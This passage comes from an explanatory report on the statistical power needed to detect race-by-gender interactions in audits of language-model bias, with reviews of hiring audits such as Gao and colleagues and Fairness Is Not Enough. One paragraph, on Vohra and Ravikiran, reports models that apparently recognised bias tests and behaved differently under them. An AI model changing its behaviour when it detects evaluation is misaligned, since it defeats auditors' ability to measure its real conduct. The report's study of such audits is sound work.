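The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average gap. If the race gap averages 6 points, an interaction of 3 points could mean a gap of 4.5 points among men and 7.5 among women. If the gap were instead 3 points among men and 9 among women, the interaction would be as large as the average gap, and the auditor would need only 4 times the data. Gelman considers half a useful starting point for typical interactions but accepts that some are much larger.

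Interactions are largest relative to the average gap when a disparity changes direction. In An and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, the interaction (0.459 points) was about six times as large as the average race gap (0.074 points). With groups of equal size, detecting the interaction would have taken about a tenth as much data as detecting the race gap. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore bases its recommended sample sizes on the interaction's shape, including whether a second attribute reverses, removes or weakens an effect.

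Confirming that an effect is weaker in one group than in another takes a lot of data. If an audit of 100 men was just large enough to detect a race gap, showing that the gap is 70% smaller among women would require twice as many groups and four times as many people in each, or 800 people in all, according to the statistics blog Data Colada.

Data Colada also warns against the common shortcut of inferring an interaction because one gap is significant and another is not. Suppose the race gap is 6 points among women and 3 among men, each with a standard error of 2.5. The gap among women is significant (p = 0.02) and the gap among men is not (p = 0.23). But the difference between the two gaps is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5 (p = 0.40), so these results are weak evidence that race matters more among women.

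### What pairing saves

An auditor can reduce *s* by filling every template with all four identities. Suppose differences in strength between applications give scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and scoring the same application repeatedly gives one of 2.5 points. If each application appears under one name, *s* includes both sources of variation and is about 10.3 points. If each appears under all four names, the differences between applications cancel and *s* falls to 2.5 points. The auditor then needs one seventeenth as many scores, which more than offsets the factor of 16.

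Even in a paired audit, an interaction half as large as a single-axis effect takes 16 times as much data to detect. A paired audit also still needs many scenarios, since race and gender may interact in loan applications but not in visa applications.

### What 35 pairs could have detected

Veldanda found no significant compounding when comparing 35 combined-group gaps with 365 single-axis gaps. If *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *s* × √(1/35 + 1/365), or 0.177*s*. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.50 standard deviations, the smallest true difference the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting.

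The average single-axis gap in explanation length was 29.9 words, with an effect size of 0.457, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 words. The test could reliably detect an increase in that gap only if it was at least half a standard deviation, or about 32 words, so the average gap for combined groups would have had to be more than twice the single-axis average.

This calculation treats all pairs as independent, although the five models responded to the same templates. The next table shows how the results change as the gaps from one template become more alike. The last column gives the chance of detecting compounding that exactly doubles the average gap.

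| Correlation within a template | Effective number of pairs | Minimum detectable effect | In words | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 and 365 | 0.50 SD | 32 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 12 and 122 | 0.86 SD | 56 | 32% |
| 1 | 7 and 73 | 1.11 SD | 72 | 21% |

Assuming a correlation of 1 is too pessimistic, because Qwen3's gaps were much larger than Llama's on the same templates. But even with a moderate correlation, the comparison would be more likely to miss a doubling than to find it.

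More single-axis data would barely have helped. Even with unlimited single-axis pairs, the minimum detectable effect with the same 35 combined-group pairs would be 0.47 standard deviations. Dividing the same 400 pairs equally between the two sets would have reduced it to 0.28, or about 18 words.

A doubling is also an optimistic assumption. When random variation dominates, two equal disparities that add up may raise the average absolute gap by only about 12%, as an earlier example showed. Here that would be an increase of fewer than 4 words, and detecting it would take about 4,800 independent pairs in each set.

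### Skewed data and simulation

These figures assume that the averages are approximately normally distributed, which is doubtful with 35 very uneven gaps. The median gap in length was 13.5 words, less than half the average, because a few gaps were very large. Veldanda's Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, so, like the median, it gives those gaps less influence than an average does.

The power of a rank test depends on how compounding is spread across the gaps. Suppose the gaps follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for skewed data, with Veldanda's average and median. If compounding doubled every combined-group gap, a Mann-Whitney test on 35 and 365 independent pairs would detect it about 85% of the time. If compounding instead multiplied one in five gaps by six and left the rest unchanged, the average would also double, but most ranks would barely move and the test would detect the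 change only about a quarter of the time.

Simulation can handle such cases. The researcher generates artificial data many times, analyses each dataset, and counts how often the result is significant, as described in *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge. To plan a larger version of Veldanda's study, an auditor could draw whole templates at random from the existing results, enlarge the combined-group gaps by a chosen amount, and run the planned test. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the power to detect that amount of compounding. Drawing whole templates preserves the correlation between models. The seven combined-group templates are too few to represent all the scenarios of interest, so the auditor should also draw from the 73 single-axis templates.

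### The price of many tests

Veldanda tested eight measures, but an audit with several axes can involve hundreds of combinations. Correcting for multiple tests makes each real effect harder to detect. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, if only one test has a small p-value, that value must be at most 0.05 divided by the number of tests to count as significant.

| Number of tests | Threshold for a lone finding | Power, if one test alone has 80% | Data needed to restore 80% |
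|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 times |
| 8 | 0.006 | 53% | 1.6 times |
| 22 | 0.002 | 40% | 1.9 times |
| 120 | 0.0004 | 23% | 2.4 times |
| 738 | 0.00007 | 12% | 3.0 times |

A regression with every interaction in Tamkin and colleagues' dataset would have 22 interaction terms, and Rahul and colleagues examined 738 pairs of attributes. If several effects are real, the correction for multiple tests becomes less strict and reduces power less. For Veldanda's comparison of explanation lengths, the strictest threshold raises the minimum detectable effect from 32 words to 41, even if all pairs are independent.

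The data needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Running 738 tests takes three times as much data as running one, while testing for an interaction half the size of a single-axis effect takes 16 times as much as testing for the effect itself. But these figures assume that the extra tests don't come from dividing the same people into smaller groups.

### Exaggerated findings

An underpowered test usually misses a real effect, and when it finds one, the estimate is usually much too large. In Gelman's example, a single-axis effect of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1 point, and an interaction of 1.4 points has a standard error of 2. The estimated interaction must be at least 3.9 points from zero to be significant, so any significant estimate will be at least 2.8 times the true size. In Gelman's simulation, significant estimates were on average more than three times the true size.

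About 4% of the significant estimates also have the wrong sign. An auditor who got one of these would report that two disadvantages partly offset each other when they compound. With a quarter as much data, the test would detect the interaction about 6% of the time. Significant estimates would average nearly seven times the true size, and about one in six would have the wrong sign.

This is a problem when researchers design an audit to measure single-axis gaps and look for interactions afterwards. Gelman warns that the data in such searches are "a lot noisier than you realize". This noise may be one reason only about half of the combinations that Rahul and colleagues flagged reappeared in a new sample. Correcting for multiple tests makes exaggeration worse, because an estimate must be even larger to pass the stricter threshold.

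### Borrowing data from related groups

Auditors who cannot collect more data on a small group can use data on related groups. A sample with only three older Muslim women may still include hundreds of women, hundreds of older people and hundreds of Muslims. An additive regression on the full sample predicts a score for older Muslim women. Partial pooling combines this prediction with the group's own average, giving the average more weight when the group is larger.

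Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the true averages of combined groups scatter around their additive predictions with a standard deviation of *t*. A group of *n* people has an average with a sampling variance of s²/n. Partial pooling gives the group's own data a weight of

t² / (t² + s²/n) = n / (n + s²/t²)

and gives the rest of the weight to the additive prediction. If *s* is 10 and *t* is 2, s²/t² is 25, so a group of 25 gets equal weight on its own average and the prediction. Suppose the additive prediction is 70 and the group's own average is 65. The last three columns show the average squared error of each method over many groups of that size, assuming the predictions themselves contain no sampling error.

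| Group size | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate | Error: own average | Error: additive prediction | Error: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 69.5 | 33.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 44% | 67.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 187 | 88% | 65.6 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 0.47 |

The pooled estimate has the smallest error at every group size, but for a group of three people it is only slightly more accurate than the additive prediction alone. In practice, the auditor must estimate *t* from the scatter of all the groups around their predictions, after subtracting sampling noise as Lum and colleagues do.

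*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) used partial pooling to measure disparities in yes-or-no outcomes. It started from the Adult Income dataset, where the smallest group has 9,216 people when the data is divided by gender, 963 when nationality is added, and 5 when race is added as well. The model predicts each group's log-odds from a separate effect for each attribute, then lets the group's estimate depart from that prediction if the group has enough data to justify it.

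The researchers tested the model on random samples of 1% of the records in Adult and in COMPAS, a dataset about a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In each sample, they estimated the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome, then compared it on a logarithmic scale with a consensus estimate from the full data.

| Average error with 1% of the data | Adult | COMPAS |
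|---|---|---|
| Raw rates for each group | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Additive regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Partial pooling | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An error of 2.11 on this scale means the ratio is wrong by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.4 for an error of 0.34. Pooling beat the raw rates on both datasets, but on COMPAS the purely additive regression did even better. With so little data, allowing for interactions can add more noise than information.

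### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use a related method in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. One of their tests involves a program that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Their samples of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

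The method starts with a separate estimate for each group, such as the share of patients the program selects for extra care. It then fits a regression to these estimates, with a term for every race, age band and gender, a term for each of the 32 groups, and terms for medical factors such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty on large coefficients makes the regression leave out terms that the data do not support. The regression reproduces the separate estimates if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same value if the penalty is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fit.

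One study treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population, so that the true value for each group was known, and drew 20 samples from it. Its pooled estimates were much more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods of pooling did about as well. But pooling reduced the uncertainty about small groups much less than it improved the estimates, with confidence intervals at most 20% narrower than those from the standard method.

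Herlihy and colleagues also tested directly for compounding by checking, as *STAR* does, whether interaction terms improve the fit of a regression. They analyzed the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recorded snippets from 105 Black and white speakers. Treating every snippet as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). After averaging each person's snippets, they found clear additive effects of race and gender but no significant interaction. Each speaker had contributed about 41 snippets on average, so the apparent evidence for an interaction came from counting the same people many times. Herlihy and colleagues add that an interaction could still exist.

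The test can also fail when the regression leaves out or mismeasures something that varies between groups. Herlihy and colleagues tried it on four artificial datasets, only one of which had an interaction between age and race built in. The test detected that interaction and correctly found none in two of the other datasets. But it falsely indicated a highly significant interaction in the fourth, where outcomes depended only on the average number of diagnoses in each group.

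### MAIHDA

Health researchers have used partial pooling most, in a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It nests individuals within combined groups, much as education researchers nest students within schools. One model estimates how much the groups' averages vary, and a second adds a separate effect for each attribute. The variation between groups that remains in the second model is due to interactions between attributes.

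Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate the method, known as MAIHDA, on simulated blood-sugar levels for 33,000 people divided into 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age. An ordinary regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients, while MAIHDA needs 13 and a measure of the remaining variation between groups. Including the separate effects of the five characteristics reduced the variance between groups from 9.33 to 0.80, so additive effects explained 91.4% of it.

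In real data too, most studies find that between 60% and 95% of the variation between groups is additive, according to *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an analysis of reading scores for 5,451 German students in 40 groups, where the figure was 91%. Six groups were at least 10 points from their additive predictions, but only one departure was significant. Native-born girls with highly educated parents in high-status jobs, who already had the highest predicted scores, did about 15 points better than predicted.

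MAIHDA also helps with multiple testing. If 384 groups with no real differences were tested separately, about 19 would appear significant by chance. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) explain in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* that pooling pulls such groups back towards their predictions. They also found that this protection weakens when some interactions are real. One strong interaction raises the estimate of *t* for the whole dataset, so the model pulls the other groups in less and some chance differences appear significant.

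### Can pooling hide compounding?

Pooling pulls estimates towards additivity, so it can hide the effect that a test of compounding is meant to detect. In Evans and colleagues' simulated data, s²/t² is about 113 once the model includes the separate effects. In the estimate for a group of ten people, the group's own data then gets only 8% of the weight. If the group's true average were 5 points worse than the additive prediction, the model's estimate would typically be only 0.4 points worse. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for small groups are more conservative, and advise researchers to check whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority.

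Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, tested MAIHDA on simulated data with known interactions. The samples ranged from 2,000 to 200,000 people, divided into 192 groups. In the smaller samples, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the methods that allow for interactions, but no more accurate than a regression that assumed there were none. Its pooling reduced the noise in these samples but recovered little of the real interaction. In the larger samples, MAIHDA was more accurate than that regression.

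The additive prediction can also absorb part of an interaction before any pooling. In the earlier loan example, white men averaged 80 points, white women 76, Black men 74 and Black women 64. The interaction is −6, but an additive regression fitted to these four averages predicts 65.5 for Black women, because their low score affects the estimated effects of both race and gender. Black women score only 1.5 points below that prediction, and the other three groups also differ from theirs by 1.5 points. With hundreds of groups, each group has much less influence on the prediction. A researcher with only four groups should calculate the interaction directly.

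*Understanding unequal ageing* reports that critics have disputed what MAIHDA's results reveal about combined disadvantage, and that Evans and colleagues consider those concerns unfounded. The main defence of pooling is that it gives more accurate estimates on average. Leckie and colleagues argue that an unpooled average for a small group is often extreme by chance, so researchers who rely on it may misdirect help. They also show that pooling improves accuracy most when differences between groups are small and data on marginalized groups are sparse.

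Pooling makes true differences harder to detect in small groups, although Bell and colleagues quote an earlier paper's claim that it makes comparisons suitably conservative "while not reducing the power to detect true differences". Pooling multiplies the ratio of a departure to its standard error by the square root of the weight on the group's own data. In Evans and colleagues' example, a group of ten must be nearly seven of its own standard errors from the additive prediction to count as significant. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require about 3.8 for 384 groups. Pooling is less strict than Bonferroni for a group of 100, which must be 2.9 standard errors away.

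Pooling is therefore better suited to estimating how hundreds of groups fare than to proving that one small group suffers compounding. An auditor interested in a specific group, such as older Muslim women, can give its interaction a separate, unpooled term in the regression and collect enough data to estimate it. Even without that term, collecting more data reduces the influence of pooling. In Evans and colleagues' example, a group's own data would get 80% of the weight in its estimate once the group had about 450 people. Reaching that size in all 384 groups would take about 173,000 people, but an auditor of a language model can generate that many responses, provided they come from enough different scenarios.

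## What tests of hiring decisions have found

Several hiring audits have collected enough data to measure an interaction between race and gender, but few have calculated one. Most rank the combined groups or compare each with a reference group. A ranking identifies the group that fares worst, but it can't show whether that group fares worse than the separate race and gender gaps predict.

### An early test with embedding models

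*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, all derived from the language model Mistral-7B. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an employer can use such a model to find the résumés closest to a job description.

The researchers put names on 554 public résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they selected the closest-matching tenth of the résumés, then tested whether the names of two groups appeared equally often among them. They did this with three models in each occupation, which gave 27 tests for each pair of groups.

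| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men fared worst. The models favored white men over them in every test and Black women over them in two thirds of the tests. The race gap looks larger among men than among women, as the subordinate male target hypothesis predicts. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that race and gender biases do not simply add up, but they did not estimate the interaction between them. Their counts of significant gaps do not measure how large the gaps were.

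A reader also can't work out an interaction between gender and race from the counts. When the researchers compared all men's names with all women's names, men won 14 of the 27 tests and women won 3. Yet women won slightly more often than men among white names, and far more often among Black names. These results can differ because each test selected the top tenth of a different pool of résumés.

The race result also depended on how common the names were. To imitate the American population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 tests and white names in 6. The comparisons in the table used the first set of names, so rarity may explain part of Black men's disadvantage against white men. It can't explain why Black women were favoured over Black men,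 because their names were about equally rare.

### Race-by-gender interactions in 2025

*Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a June 2025 test of chatbots, used as a hiring manager might use them. The test covered 13 versions of eight free services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each version rated three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100: a strong one for a finance director, a fairly good one for a human resources (HR) manager, and a weak one for a head of fraud prevention. The name on each résumé signalled a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. With three names per group and three repetitions, each version gave each group nine ratings per job.

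The main analysis compares résumés with names from the six groups to a résumé with no name, so it doesn't test for an interaction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rated the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. That shows a reaction to names in general, and only the differences between groups are relevant to compounding.

A second analysis does test for interactions. Of 39 possible tests (13 chatbots and three jobs), five were significant at the 0.05 level. The strongest result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the HR job, with F(2,102) = 4.0 and p = 0.023. The F statistic compares the variation associated with the interaction to the unexplained variation, and the numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and ratings. With 54 ratings, the second number should be 48, not 102, but correcting it would only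 raise the p-value to about 0.024.

If no interactions existed, 39 tests would produce about two significant results on average. They would produce five or more about 4% of the time if the tests were independent, so together the five significant results are weak evidence of some interaction. But two of them come from Grok 3, which gave all six groups the same average rating, to one decimal place, in both jobs. Any interaction there is too small to affect an applicant. Without those two tests, three of the remaining 37 are significant, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 28% of the time. None of the five results would remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which would require a p-value of 0.0064 or less for all five to count, and 0.0013 or less for a single one.

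The other three positive results come from Google's Gemini models, and they differ in which groups are disadvantaged. The table shows each group's average difference, in points, from the nameless résumé. The last row is the interaction between race and gender for Black and white applicants.

| Group | Gemini 2.5 Flash, HR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, HR | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | −14.9 | −1.6 | −21.4 |
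| White women | −5.4 | +1.8 | −8.3 |
| Black men | −5.3 | −6.4 | −18.8 |
| Black women | −6.0 | +2.0 | −20.8 |
| Hispanic men | −3.3 | +0.8 | −17.1 |
| Hispanic women | −4.8 | +0.7 | −23.8 |
| Interaction | −10.2 | +5.0 | −15.1 |

For the HR job, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked white men down much more than anyone else, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly marked down Black men, so the interactions have opposite signs for the same résumé. For the fraud job, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked white women down much less than the other groups. Black women never got the lowest score in these three cases. An auditor who looked only at the interaction of −10.2 might report compounding against Black women, even though they scored 8.9 points above white men.

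The test also had little statistical power. The effect size reported for white men in the HR job implies that Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With nine ratings per group, the interaction for Black and white applicants has a standard error of about 5.3 points. The interaction would have to be about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

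A chatbot can also appear fair because it cannot judge résumés. When *Fairness Is Not Enough* matched résumés with the wrong jobs, Grok 3 gave the HR and fraud résumés 92 each for the HR post, and the finance résumé 89. A model that gives every résumé about 90 points will show no gaps by gender, race, age or religion, whether these are tested singly or in combination.

### Differences in the tails

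The average gap can be near zero even when a few applicants see large changes, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. These large changes lie in the tails (the two extreme ends) of the distribution.

*Bias in the Tails* (April 2026) examines such changes in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job.

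On average, the eight groups defined by race and gender received almost identical summaries. Length differed by at most 0.71 words or punctuation marks, and emotional tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger differences were in the fourth sentence of the summaries. In one case, Llama's summary for an applicant to a chief executive's job mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that measures how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first version 0.08 and the second 0.90.

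To decide which differences were unusually large, the researchers ran every prompt twice with the same name and different random seeds. They set a threshold that only 5% of these same-name differences exceeded, then counted how often two different names produced a difference above it. Different names crossed the threshold clearly more often than repeated runs did in the three open models, but about as often in GPT-4o-mini.

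The researchers then asked two models to rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the full summary or only the fourth sentence. The next table, which covers summaries written by Gemma, compares each applicant's highest and lowest ratings under the eight names.

| Model giving the rating | Text it read | Average gap between highest and lowest | Applicants with a gap of 2 or more |
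|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% |

When the models rated résumés directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group differences disappeared (p > 0.50), but large gaps for individual applicants became more than twice as common. An audit of group averages would have missed that ratings depended more on the applicant's name.

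Much of this instability has little to do with identity. Where changing the name made a large difference to the fourth sentence, changing only the random seed also did so in 72 to 88% of cases. That figure would be about 20% if the two effects were unrelated, so name changes mostly affected assessments that were already unstable. Names still had some effect of their own. In seven of eight analyses, two names from different racial groups were more likely to produce a large difference than two from the same group.

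*Bias in the Tails* compares groups and pairs of names, and found no group unusually likely to have the highest or lowest rating of the eight. It doesn't estimate an interaction. Compounding in the tails would mean, for example, that Black women received very poor assessments more often than the separate race and gender effects predict. An auditor could test for this by calculating the interaction for the share of each group below a low cutoff, instead of for the average.

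### A reversal between model generations

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the largest comparison across model generations. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair differed only in whether they had a Black- or white-associated name. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether it would call each applicant back for a telephone interview.

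The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model, half with Black-associated names and half with white-associated ones. It covered 13 of the models, and the next table shows eight of them. A positive race gap means the model called back white applicants more often, and a positive gender gap means it called back men more often. Gaps in brackets are not significant at the 0.05 level.

| Model | Release | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
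|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants and men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no significant race gap. Of the 12 later models in the gender test, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap. Even the clear gaps came from a small share of decisions. GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of Black-white pairs, calling back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

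Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training moved models away from the patterns in their source text, but they did not test this. Their evidence for the older pattern comes from one model, GPT-3.5, and which gender it favours depends on the task. It favoured women over men when An and colleagues had it score résumés.

### The interaction in the same data

The gender test includes Black women, Black men, white women and white men, so it could show whether race and gender interact. Gao and colleagues don't report the interaction, but their published intervals show the smallest interaction the test could detect.

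GPT-3.5's gender gap has a 95% confidence interval from 1.71 to 2.13 percentage points. The interval is 0.42 points wide, or 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.107. The published gap is the equally weighted average of the gender gaps among white and Black applicants. Let *a* and *b* be the variances of these two estimates, and assume their errors are uncorrelated.

variance of the average gap = (a + b)/4

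variance of the interaction = a + b

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps. Its standard error is about 0.214 percentage points, twice that of their average. A test at the 0.05 level would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction 2.8 times this standard error, or 0.6 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The assumption of uncorrelated errors needs checking, because each advertisement appears in several pairs. If all 48,048 pairs were independent, the number of split decisions would imply a standard error of 0.105. The published interval allows for correlation between pairs that share an advertisement, and its standard error is almost the same, so the correlation must be weak. If the errors in the two gaps were positively correlated, the test could detect an even smaller interaction.

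An interaction of 0.6 points could mean a gender gap of 1.62 points among white applicants and 2.22 among Black applicants. If the interaction were half as large as the average gender gap, or 0.96 points, the test would detect it more than 99% of the time. For the other models, the minimum detectable interaction ranges from about 0.4 to 0.9 points. These data could therefore give a far more precise estimate of any compounding between race and gender than the nine ratings per group in *Fairness Is Not Enough*.

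The calculation is best done with the gender test alone, which includes all four groups. The race and gender tests must have differed in something besides race and gender, because GPT-oss-120b, another of the 14 models, output "yes" for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test.

### When the single gaps are advantages

The term "compounding disadvantage" applies only when each single gap is a disadvantage. For GPT-3.5, the race and gender gaps both went against Black women. As an earlier section showed, the average race and gender gaps add up to the gap between Black women and white men when the four groups have equal weight. If the two tests are comparable, Black women should therefore have been about 4.0 percentage points behind white men, regardless of any interaction between race and gender.

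For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding the gender and race effects in the same way puts Black women about 3.2 points ahead of white men. An auditor who checks only whether Black women face a compounded disadvantage relative to white men would find none, and might miss that white men come last if the effects simply add.

The meaning of the interaction also changes. Suppose the interaction for DeepSeek-V3.1 is +1 percentage point, so that the model favours Black applicants by 1.54 points among women and 0.54 among men. Black women would then have a compounding advantage, and white men would rank last.

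A negative interaction between race and gender could disadvantage Black women even though the model favours both Black applicants and women on average. If the interaction were −3 points, Black men would lead white men by 2.54 points, but Black women would trail white women by 0.46. Black applicants would still lead by 1.04 points on average. An interaction of that size would be about ten standard errors from zero in these data, so it would be easy to detect.

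When a test covers more axes, a group may have an advantage on some and a disadvantage on others, as older Black women did in Tamkin and colleagues' test of Claude 2.0. An audit should therefore report the signed average for every combined group as well as the interaction.

### Audits from late 2026

In the newest models, hiring gaps by race or gender alone may be too small to measure. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they paired each of 12 profiles from *AgentFairBench* with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

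In hiring decisions, the gap for Black applicants was −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to +0.2). Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. The study tested whether group differences depended on question format, but it did not test whether race and gender interacted, which is possible even when average gaps are small. If the errors for women and men are uncorrelated, the five models' combined hiring decisions would be enough to detect an interaction of about 1 percentage point.

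The models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four identical profiles under names from different racial groups, the models always ranked the profiles equally. They also did so when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In 89% of those cases, the models later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. When the profiles differed in quality, the models gave this description unprompted only 2% of the time, so the researchers based their ranking results on these comparisons. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or gender.

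*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models estimated higher salaries for men, whereas some other recent audits have found that models favour women. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women in six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white). Five models, most of them several generations old, estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate for the men's versions was 0.98 to 2.82% higher than for the women's.

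In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated pay $899 a year higher for men than for women. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same model chose women for callbacks more often than men. A model can therefore favour one gender when choosing whom to interview and the other when suggesting pay.

Part of the salary gap comes from wording, because the women's versions used words such as "understanding" and the men's versions used words such as "technical". Keita and colleagues combined each set of words with both men's and women's names, titles and pronouns on 300 résumés to separate the effect of wording from that of stated gender. The male-associated words raised the salary estimates in all eight cases. The male name, title and pronouns raised them in four cases, and accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in those four.

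The men's versions also received higher average estimates than the women's in every racial group. Keita and colleagues estimate this gap separately for each group. The race and gender comparisons they describe are between men and women of one racial group, or between racial groups of one gender. Neither kind tests whether the gender gap differs by race, though the 12 versions of every résumé would allow such a test. Comparisons with the white versions need more care because, in a separate check, four models identified those versions as white only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

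In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested directly for an interaction between race and gender. They had six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, play job seekers from four racial groups and two genders. The models read 20 pairs of job advertisements and rated their interest in each job from 1 to 10. One advertisement in each pair welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

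For each model and advertisement, the researchers subtracted the man's rating from the woman's. These differences did not vary significantly by race for the welcoming advertisements (p = 0.62) or the others (p = 0.21). Within each racial group, women's and men's average ratings differed by at most 0.16 points. With the "cultural fit" advertisements, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78. The result helps show how these models imagine applicants, but the study did not test hiring decisions.

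Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the same models act as recruiters but varied race and gender in separate experiments, so they could not test whether the effects of race and gender interact.

| Average recommendation, from 1 to 10 | Welcoming advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian candidates | 8.26 | 6.69 |
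| Hispanic candidates | 8.38 | 6.41 |

The "cultural fit" advertisements lowered the scores of Black candidates most, by 2.20 points, but white candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advertisement. The drop removed most of Black candidates' advantage over white candidates. Which group appears worst off therefore depends on whether a test measures the drop in scores or the scores themselves.

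None of the audits in this section varied age or religion. Keita and colleagues came closest to testing religion by including Arab applicants, but they did not state anyone's faith and kept the age band the same in all 12 versions. None of these results show how a model would judge an application from an older Muslim woman.

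## What tests of question answering, advice and generated text have found

Unlike hiring scores, answers to many questions about people are right or wrong regardless of who those people are, so researchers can count a model's errors and check whether they follow stereotypes.

### The BBQ benchmark

The widely used Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions expanded from 325 handwritten templates, each about a documented stereotype.

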